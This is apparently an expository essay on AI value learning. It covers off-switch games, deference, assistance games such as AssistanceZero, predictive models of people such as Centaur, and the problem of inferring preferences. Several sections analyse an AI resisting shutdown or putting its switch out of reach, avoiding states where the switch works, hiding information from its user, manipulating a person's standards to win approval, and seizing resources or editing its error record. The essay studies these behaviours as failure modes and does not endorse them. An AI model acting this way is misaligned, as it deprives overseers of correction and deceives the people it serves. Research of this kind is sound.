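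A robot that is extremely uncertain about what a person wants can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more as the number of possible actions grew. The robot also needs to estimate how often the person makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the person's tastes and the noise in her choices as a single hidden "type", and her choice as a signal of it.

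### Learning enough to stop deferring

In the formula, the gain from deferring shrinks as σ shrinks, so a robot has less reason to defer as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, starts from this point. Arbital's article of that name points out that the off-switch game leaves out an option: the machine can avoid shutdown, keep gathering evidence about what people value, and then act on what it has learned.

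Suppose the robot in the example could also put its switch out of Ana's reach, study her without losing any value, and then decide for itself, with a probability d of misjudging the action. That would be worth 7 − 13d, which is more than deferring is worth whenever d is smaller than e. So once the robot expects to become a better judge of Ana's interests than she is, it does better by its own reckoning if she can't turn it off. This gives it a reason to protect itself now, before it has learned anything.

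Building a machine that believes it can't learn any more about human values from observation wouldn't prevent this. The machine defers only because it expects human behaviour to track the true values, and if it does, the machine can learn from it. Arbital adds that deferring is worthwhile only when the remaining possibilities conflict. A machine that has narrowed the true goal down to either paperclips or staples can fill half the universe with each, and will probably score better on average than by deferring to people.

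A good reply to this argument is that it doesn't refute the use of uncertain utilities. If the machine's starting assumptions are good enough for the evidence to lead it to what people really value, then by the time it stops deferring it is pursuing the right goal, and its refusal does little harm. If it ends up with the wrong values, its prior or its rule for turning behaviour into evidence was wrong. That is a serious fault, but a machine without any uncertainty would be worse off. Arbital concedes that if anyone could write down a prior that reliably led to human values, the remaining task would be to build an AI that used it. But it also reports that, as of 2017, critics had quickly rejected every formal proposal for one.

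This reply saves the method but leaves it much less reassuring. People most need an off switch when the machine's assumptions are wrong, and in those cases a machine that has finished learning may resist being switched off.

### Errors in the machine's own assumptions

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how small such a fault can be. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is always worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the risky action appears to be worth either 2 or 54.

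The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, since both figures are greater than 1. This causes the loss of 50 points in 5% of games, or 2.5 points per game on average, and no game can yield more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the machine can correctly infer that the person wants it to stop and still calculate that continuing is worth more. The mistake is in the formula that connects θ to reward, not in the machine's model of human error. Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

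Carey then wires the machine to obey every shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action and then shutdown, which earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the states where the switch works if it has a route around them. Carey also tries compensating the machine for whatever reward it loses by shutting down. Small differences in reward then decide the outcome. The machine stays where the switch works if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but not if it can gain slightly by reusing the switch's parts.

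Milli and colleagues suggested a way to detect faulty models. The machine obeys for a trial period and compares the person's orders with its predictions. If it predicted them badly, it defers to the person from then on. Carey's counterexample is a machine whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time.

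The theorems about deference still hold, because they assume that the machine has correct beliefs about θ. Carey argues that an off switch is for when something has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on everything else being right. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thinks an assistance game could probably accommodate such a design, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone, not to assistance games themselves.

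### Why a machine might not ask

Even a machine with no programming errors may not defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Russell's book in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and if she does, the booking is worth 30 on average.

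Neth then makes Rob more confident, with possible values from −10 to +90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%. Her answer might be misleading because she misspeaks, Rob mishears her, or she deceives herself about what she likes.

The same calculation gives very different limits on human error for different beliefs:

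| What the machine believes about the action | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.7, −20 with probability 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| Anywhere from −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Neth accepts that if Rob has a reasonable prior, he is right not to ask. If he has good grounds for thinking that Alice will love the hotel, a small chance of a misleading "no" is a reason to go ahead. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers the need to specify people's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the prior correctly, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that a single failure to ask could have irreversible consequences, as in another of Russell's examples, where a machine considers a plan to stop climate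 change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

Neth also questions whether machines will always value information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn something, because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should allow for some chance of updating incorrectly. Any such chance breaks the theorem's guarantee in some situations.

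A machine can also be willing to listen to a person without deferring to her. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time and Rob is free to decide after hearing her. If she says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and she stands to gain far more than she could lose, so Rob books it anyway. If he had to follow her answer, he would not be willing to listen to her.

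These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. Neth thinks the rate could be substantial, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. He still accepts the broader idea of teaching machines as we go along instead of fixing their goals in advance.

### When neither side sees everything

The original game assumes that both players can see the whole state of the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) instead gives the person and the machine separate, incomplete observations. Deferring can then be a mistake even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a robot's sensor detects mould in coffee beans that look fine to Ana. If the robot asks whether to throw them out but can't tell her about the mould, she will sensibly say no. A robot that shares her goals does better by throwing them out without asking, but a robot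 with a broken sensor would reason in the same way.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether a helpful machine would ever hide information from the person it serves. They count an action as interference if it leaves the person with less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons a machine that fully shares the person's goals might do this.

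The first reason a machine might hide information is to communicate. A robot that can't speak might turn Ana's kitchen thermometer to the wall as an agreed sign that the milk has gone off, hiding the temperature to tell her something more important. Emmons and colleagues prove that some games require actions like this even when the person plays optimally. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the machine's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the person can learn. In this example, the hidden thermometer gives Ana useful information if she knows the code.

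A machine might also hide information to find out what someone prefers. If Ben can see that the coffee is nearly finished, he may choose tea even if he prefers coffee. If the robot covers the jar, his choice reveals which drink he prefers, and the robot can use that knowledge every morning afterwards. The incentive to hide information disappears if Ben plays the game optimally, or if he has a way to tell the robot his preferences.

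The remaining reason is human error. Suppose that one café is always better for Ana than another, by 8 points on half of all days and by 2 points on the rest, and that she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If she knows only that the average difference is 5, she picks the worse café less than 1% of the time. If the robot tells her the exact difference each day, she picks the worse one on about 12% of the 2-point days. The extra detail lowers her average score by about 0.09 points a day, so a robot that models her this way has a reason to withhold it.

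Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Real users won't usually know the policy. In an experimental model, they found that the machine's incentive to interfere grew with its private information, which is a concern if AI systems come to know much more than the people they assist. Russell mentioned this work in his talk, saying that a machine in such a game wouldn't hide a mess under the bed, as he did as a child, but that there are other failures to watch for.

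### An assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant must work out what she is building by watching her. Both players gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point for each mistake.

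PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places blocks in the wrong positions, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

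AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network takes the history of the game and predicts four things: which actions are promising, how well the rest of the game will go, which block belongs in each position, and what the person will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures before each move, then adjusts the network to match the results. With a simulated person, the PPO assistant built none of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% of it and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

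Training also required a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models. The models that only pursued the reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real people's actions badly. After three minutes, the Boltzmann model had completed 79% of a house, while real people had completed 25%. Assistants trained with these models performed worst. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, completing about 9% in the same time. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation with planning and completed 26%.

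Laidlaw and colleagues used that combined model to compare their assistant with two others. The first imitated builders and acted only when it could predict the person's next action with confidence, much as code-completion tools do. They made the second by training the first further on recordings of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
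|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They also ran a study with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the assistant trained on the expert's recordings, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

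This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a vast number of goals and real people. It bears much less on the objections from Arbital, Carey and Neth. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was about right. The reward formula was correct, and each person had an exact blueprint of what she wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, the method that assistance games would replace in chatbots. RLHF would have required people to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up.

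One proposal is to use this approach to train a language model. The assistant would talk to a simulated user who has a task that the assistant can't see, and a second model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Since the score would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. For programming, the score could come from tests hidden from the user, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed. Someone would still have to write the task descriptions and the tests, which is easier for code than for what a person wants from life.

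In his 2024 talk, Russell called the Minecraft work exciting but said that assistance-game systems were "not ready" to replace ChatGPT or Gemini. He said researchers still had to work out, among other things, how real people depart from rationality, how to stop machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and how to serve many people at once.

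## Machines that predict people

Laidlaw and colleagues found that models trained on recordings of people building in Minecraft predicted the builders' actions much better than models that assumed people pursue a reward. Some researchers would build the whole AI system around prediction. A predictive model of people only has to be right about what they will do, say or judge, so it doesn't need a theory of what they want or a way to tell their sensible actions from their mistakes.

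### Predictive coding, step by step

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain, and engineers also use it as a learning method. According to the theory, the brain keeps a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict sensory input. The difference between the predicted and actual input is the prediction error, and the brain adjusts its model to reduce this error. Most versions have a stack of layers, in which each layer predicts the state of the one below and the lowest predicts the sensory input. The Alignment Forum's entry *predictive processing* describes a generalisation called active inference, which explains action in nearly the same terms as perception.

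Suppose a heating controller expects a room to be at 21 degrees, and its thermometer reads 18. Thermometers can be wrong, so the controller doesn't simply adopt the reading. It takes an average weighted by its confidence in each number. The usual measure of confidence is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If p is the precision of the expectation and s is the precision of the reading, then:

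estimate = (p × 21 + s × 18) / (p + s)

With equal confidence in the expectation and the reading, the estimate is 19.5. A predictive coding network reaches it in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the total error. If each step is a quarter of the net pull from the expectation and the reading, the estimate goes from 21 to 20.25, 19.88 and 19.69, and eventually settles at 19.5, where the two pulls cancel.

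Now suppose the controller gives its expectation of 21 degrees a hundred times as much weight as the reading of 18. The estimate becomes (100 × 21 + 18) / 101, or about 20.97. This is still almost three degrees above the reading, and adjusting the estimate further won't help. The controller can then remove the error only by heating the room until the thermometer reads 21. A heavily weighted expectation therefore works as a goal, and an engineer would call the 21 a set point.

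How firmly the controller holds its expectation also determines how long the goal lasts. Suppose the room stays at 18 degrees and each estimate becomes the next expectation. If the controller is equally confident in its expectation and the reading, it expects less than 18.4 degrees after three readings and soon stops trying to heat the room. If it is a hundred times more confident in its expectation, that expectation takes about 70 readings to fall halfway to 18.

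We ordinarily think a belief should change to fit the world, while an intention is something we try to make the world fit. Predictive coding describes both as expectations that differ in how easily they change. But people use the two very differently. If Ana predicts rain, she takes an umbrella and stops planning a picnic. If she wants rain for her garden, she remembers that it may stay dry and fills the watering can. Something other than evidence must keep the second kind of expectation from changing, and in a machine that would be whatever its designers built in.

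The controller's error also depends on what the thermometer reads, so warming the thermometer with a hairdryer would remove the error just as warming the room would. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, describes a similar risk in language models. A powerful model that is trained to predict the next piece of text and can take its own earlier outputs into account could in theory learn to seize resources so that it received only easily predictable inputs. It might also edit the memory that holds its error score. Kiefer doubts that today's systems are likely to become successful schemers by themselves, because he thinks they lack the kind of motivation that living things have.

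### Would a predictive machine share our morals?

The philosopher William Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that predictive machines would come to share people's moral motives, including valuing humanity as an end and avoiding harmful actions, whatever motives they started with. His reasoning is roughly that such a machine learns and acts by reducing prediction error, and that most of the human conduct it learns from is fairly moral and contains no successful attempts to take over the world. A machine that came to expect this kind of conduct would reduce its error by behaving the same way.

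Ratoff also argues that any future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive architecture. People may choose to build it that way, or the architecture may be the easiest or only route to general intelligence. This matters because Ratoff worries about bad actors who wouldn't bother to give their machines good values. If every capable machine acquired decent motives by learning to predict, it would matter less who built it.

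A machine that only tries to match the record of human conduct would probably be safe, because it would act much like an average person. This is true of any system trained to make human data as probable as possible, whether or not it uses predictive coding. But people want superintelligent machines to do things that people can't, and a machine that acts like an average person won't do them. Someone who wants more from it will write the desired results into its expectations, as the engineer did with the 21 degrees, and the architecture doesn't limit what those results can be.

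The mathematics supports this reply. Suppose a machine expects tea with probability 73% and coffee with probability 27%, and acts to bring about what it expects. If we treat the logarithm of each probability as a reward, tea is worth about 1 point more than coffee, the same gap we inferred from Ben's choices with the Boltzmann rule. An engineer can usually also turn a reward function into expectations, by making each outcome's probability proportional to exp(reward). Choosing a machine's fixed expectations is then the same task as choosing its reward function.

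A well-known puzzle about predictive minds is why a creature that only wants to avoid surprise wouldn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual answer is that living things have firm built-in expectations of food, warmth and company, so an empty room would surprise them. But those expectations are goals, and someone would have to choose them for a machine.

I am not sure how safe the pure predictor is. Most people in the historical record never had a realistic chance of seizing power, so their failure to do it is weak evidence about what they would have done with the chance. A very capable machine would often have that chance, and the few people who had it behaved worse than the rest.

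Today's leading systems don't settle whether Ratoff is right about architecture. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then usually train it further with rewards. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the researcher Jan Kulveit suggests viewing the first stage as a strange edge case of active inference, one that lacks the fast loop between action and perception. When a person moves her hand, what she sees changes at once, but a model at this stage receives text that its own outputs didn't influence. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* applies the predictive picture to people rather than machines and treats it as a difficulty for value learning.

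### How well language models predict choices

Language models are the most developed predictive models of people. During training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token a person wrote. Researchers can use the same penalty to score predictions of human choices if they describe the choices in words.

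Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and added trainable parameters equal to about 0.15% of the original total. They then trained these on transcripts of the experiments, counting only errors on the words that recorded people's responses.

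Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

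Centaur also did well on some tasks that were missing from its training data. On a familiar decision task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships, its penalty was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. In a game with three options instead of two, the figures were 0.42 and 0.98. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training contained no logic experiments.

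In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur used the task descriptions at all. They chose four tasks on which it performed especially well. In one test they removed the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to always answer J. A system that followed the order would have predicted people very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the list of earlier choices, it still beat those models on two tasks. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so the descriptions did help, but much of its success may come from patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat their last choice.

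A model can be good at predicting someone's next choice and bad at acting like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the game these rates swap. A model that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right on most rounds, because the player seldom switches. If the model plays the game itself, it may never switch, even after the rates swap.

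Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In the slot-machine game, Namazova and colleagues had the models predict the choices of a simple learning program, and Centaur did this better than Llama. When each model played alone, though, Llama behaved more like the program. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second game, people explore more when they know they have several turns left, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing the same game alone, scored 54.1 on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. They had measured overall scores and used a summary measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues examined how choices changed from turn to turn.

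O'Grady (2025) reported further objections for Science's news site, including that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people manage about seven, and could respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than a person can (figures as quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive*, 2025). All humans have limits on memory and reaction speed, but the training data did little to teach Centaur those limits.

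In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that Centaur could probably fit almost any data with a regular pattern, even data from imaginary people whose memories became clearer with time. They therefore deny that it is a step towards a theory of how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a task in which some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was rewarded last time and others mix the two. Centaur produces a similar spread of behaviour, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

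These criticisms are less damaging to alignment than to psychology, because a system can serve people without thinking the way they do. But the system also has to work in situations its training data didn't cover. There, a forecast based on the reasons for a choice is more likely to be accurate than one based on the habits people show in laboratories.

### Predicting what people say and what they do

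*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to predict particular people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys, games and experiments, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

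The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers. The researchers removed the target answers and overlapping questions from the model's input. The table gives the share of answers the model predicted correctly on the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and its average error in the games, where choices run from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers right | Error in games |
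|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.39 |
| Typical answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Predictions based only on traits such as age, sex and politics were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and the consistency of people's own answers. The model still got 67.1% of the survey answers right with a random 80% of the interview transcript removed.

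In the games, by contrast, the extra information didn't help. None of the simulations built with Claude did reliably better than predicting the average choice for everyone, and their choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. The smaller model had a lower error, but this was because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This matters for learning values from a predictive model, because people's statements about their values are easier to predict than their actions.

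The simulations also exaggerated how much people respond to events. In the five experiments, the predicted effects were typically 4.9 times the real ones even when the simulations used interviews and surveys, and 8.2 times when they used only demographics. The simulations still ranked the experiments well by effect size. Their predictions also varied less than people's real answers. An assistant with these faults would treat Ana as more typical than she is, and would expect its actions to change her mind more than they would.

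More training may correct some of this. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron to measure psychological traits, predict individuals' behaviour and match the responses of whole populations. They report that in their own evaluations it predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than leading general models, and that its errors in estimating the size of experimental effects were 82% to 94% smaller.

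Predicting groups requires much less information. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews and can run on a laptop. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The Claude models did better on new questions: about 4.7% of the smaller system's predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the two Claude models.

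### Imitating the person

The simplest way to turn a system that predicts people into an agent is to have it do what it predicts a person would do next. A robot could use all its data about Ana to calculate the probabilities of her possible next actions, make a random choice weighted by those probabilities, perform the chosen action and repeat.

An imitator like this would copy Ana's mistakes. It would also have to continue from its own earlier choices, as Centaur did in the slot-machine game, so accurate individual predictions wouldn't guarantee sensible behaviour over a whole morning. Its training data would also leave out much of what Ana does, because she may leave no trace a machine can learn from when she decides what to think about, or notices a problem and lets it go.

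The earlier objection that an imitator does no more than people do needs qualifying. A thousand copies of a good engineer, working day and night at many times human speed, could do things that no engineer has done. This makes imitation more useful than the objection implies, but it also weakens the case for its safety, because there is no record of how a person behaves as a thousand fast copies.

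A more fundamental objection, from Russell, is that an imitator will adopt people's goals as its own. He argues that the simplest way to imitate something that pursues goals is to develop a process like the one that produced its behaviour. In his words, the chatbot that pressed a user to marry it had "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". He thinks developers are creating such goals on purpose, because imitation is intrinsic to the method.

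The first step of this argument is plausible, since anyone predicting what Ana will write to her landlord does better by working out what she wants from him. But a model can represent her goal as a fact about her without adopting it, and it has to represent the conflicting goals of millions of other writers too. The marriage proposal doesn't show that the model had adopted a goal, because a model might also produce it by continuing the kind of conversation in which a character proposes.

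The difference between wanting something and predicting a person who wants it matters less once the system acts. A robot that does whatever Ana would do in its place will take the last of the coffee, and she loses it whether the robot wants coffee or only predicts what she would do. Russell's objection is therefore strong against a system that acts by imitating Ana, but much weaker against a model that answers questions about what she would do.

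A designer could instead have the robot imitate someone who aims to help Ana, such as a devoted assistant, so that the goal it copies is at least roughly right. But real assistants also want pay, holidays and sometimes their employer's job, so the designer would need examples of help given without those motives. Even with such examples, the robot would learn no more about how to help than the assistants knew.

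### Acting on predicted approval

The other way to use a predictive model is to predict which action people would endorse. In one proposal, developers train a language model first on ordinary text and then on a wide range of questions and answers. These include questions that nobody could answer at the time but whose answers came out later, so that the model can learn to go beyond human knowledge. Before each action, the system gives the model a description of the situation and the user's values, has it predict which action people will consider best in hindsight, and takes that action.

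This avoids some of the problems of imitation. Ana may not know how to repair her coffee machine, but she can tell whether a repair worked. The system also has no reason to take the last scoop for itself if it predicts that she would object. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be uncertain about her preferences to accept shutdown. If people reliably disapprove of machines that resist being switched off, an accurate model will predict that disapproval however much it has learned about them.

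The risk of manipulation depends largely on how the system uses its predictions. Suppose it considers thousands of plans, predicts how likely Ana is to approve of each one afterwards, and carries out the plan with the highest probability. An honest plan might score 90%. Another plan, which includes talking Ana out of her old standards, might score 97%, so the system would choose it. This could happen even if the predictions were perfectly accurate and the predictor had no goal of manipulating anyone. Searching for the highest score would be enough to produce the manipulation, because predicted approval would be serving as a reward function.

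The proposal is meant to avoid this by having the system make a single prediction of which action people will call best, rather than search for the plan that wins the most approval. But acting on the prediction can make it come true. If the system predicts that the manipulative plan will be called best and carries it out, Ana will later say that it was the best one.

A card trick shows how hard it is to rule out that a model steers the world towards its predictions. Someone tells the model that if it answers "yes" he will put the queen of hearts on the table, and if it answers "no" he will put down a random card from a full deck. He then asks whether the card will be a heart. "Yes" is certain to be correct, while "no" is correct three times out of four. The idea is that a model that steers will answer "yes", and a pure predictor will answer "no" because a random card usually isn't a heart.

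The test doesn't separate the two so neatly. Let q be the probability that the predictor gives to its own answer being "yes". Then:

P(heart) = q + (1 − q) / 4

The probability of a heart is above one half whenever q is above one third. If the predictor has no idea what it will answer, q is one half and a heart is 62.5% likely, so it also answers "yes". According to the proposal, this problem is possible but unlikely in a well-trained model.

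Its remedy is for developers to train the model further on games that it could win either honestly or by exploiting a bug, using examples in which the honest move counts as best. As the system gained experience, it would produce new examples, and a panel of its earlier versions and a human reviewer would accept only those that nearly all of them rated safe. This check should catch a recent version that has drifted from the others. It would be less effective against a mistake that all the versions learned from the same original data, or a plan that had also fooled the human reviewer.

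Another remedy is to predict the judgment Ana would make before the action instead of after it. The system would predict whether she would agree to a plan if she understood now what it would do, including how it would change her opinions. She would then reject a plan to talk her out of her standards, because she still has them. But she would lose the benefit of hindsight, which is valuable when she can't tell in advance what she will like.

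Even with perfect predictions, someone has to choose which of a person's judgments the robot should follow. Ana may ask for her afternoon coffee despite her January resolution, be glad of it ten minutes later, and wish at three in the morning that the robot had refused. A good enough model could predict all of these reactions, but the predictions would not determine whether the robot should make the coffee.

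## The argument that inferring values restates the problem

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is a thought experiment about the gap between predicting people and knowing what they want. He makes the problem "easy" by removing every practical obstacle, so that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

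The table covers situations she will never meet and her answers to every question anyone could ask her, so watching or interviewing her further could add nothing to it. Christiano still considers the problem wide open, and he thinks it would be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose Clara has smoked for ten years. When her doctor asks, she says she wants to quit. After lunch she lights another cigarette. A machine with her table has both facts and can predict each cigarette to the minute.

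If the machine only does what the table predicts, it will light the cigarette too. Developers usually improve a model of behaviour by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model would just copy what Clara does. To do better than her, the machine has to depart from the table, but only in some places. It should help her stop smoking if the cigarette is a mistake, but not if she talks about quitting only to keep her doctor happy. The machine therefore needs an account of which behaviour is a mistake, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

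Predictive accuracy can't supply that account. In one model, Clara values her health and gives in to cravings. In another, she values smoking and says what worried people want to hear. If we work out both models in enough detail, they produce the same table, so they score the same on any test of accuracy. Ben's occasional coffees raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since they could be slips or a liking for change.

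The error models in use are much simpler than this. Most assume random noise in the recordings, or the Boltzmann rule. Christiano objects that people's decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which is no use to a machine that is trying to help Clara. Cognitive science might find a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

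Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of people and good imitations of experts anyway. He is interested in what else people would need to know to control AI.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a set of theorems. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with what we observe if

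p(R) = π

Like Christiano, they assume the machine has more information than it would in practice. They give it the person's whole policy and an exact model of her environment. To keep the mathematics simple, they also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation and that every reward lies between −1 and 1.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Clara's behaviour is therefore compatible with a passion for health, for smoking or for stamp collecting, as long as she would behave this way whatever she wanted. Observation rules out planners that could never produce her behaviour, but it rules out no reward functions.

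Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem. To calculate how strongly Clara's behaviour supports a reward function, a machine has to add up over all the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term is the probability of each planner before the machine has seen any behaviour, and someone has to provide it. Maximum entropy IRL gives all the probability to one planner, the Boltzmann rule.

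IRL researchers knew that behaviour can fit many reward functions, but the older kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change any choices, so a machine doesn't need to know the scale. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that most of the remaining ambiguity disappears if a machine can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. Ambiguity about mistakes would remain, because Clara's table already covers every environment.

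### How costly a wrong guess could be

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad a wrong guess is by regret, which is how far a policy's expected total reward falls short of the best possible total. They use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

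We can see why by taking a reward function together with its opposite. Let D be the largest gap between the best and the worst total on any one reward function, and let R be the reward function with that gap. Whatever a policy gains on R, it loses on −R, so its two regrets always add up to the same amount:

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = D

At least one of them must therefore be D/2 or more.

Suppose a machine has to decide whether to throw away Clara's cigarettes. Throwing them away scores 1 if she wants that and −1 if she doesn't, and leaving them alone has the opposite scores. Whichever it chooses, it may end up 2 points below the best result. If it tosses a coin, it averages 0, which is 1 point below the best result whatever she wants. No policy has a better worst case.

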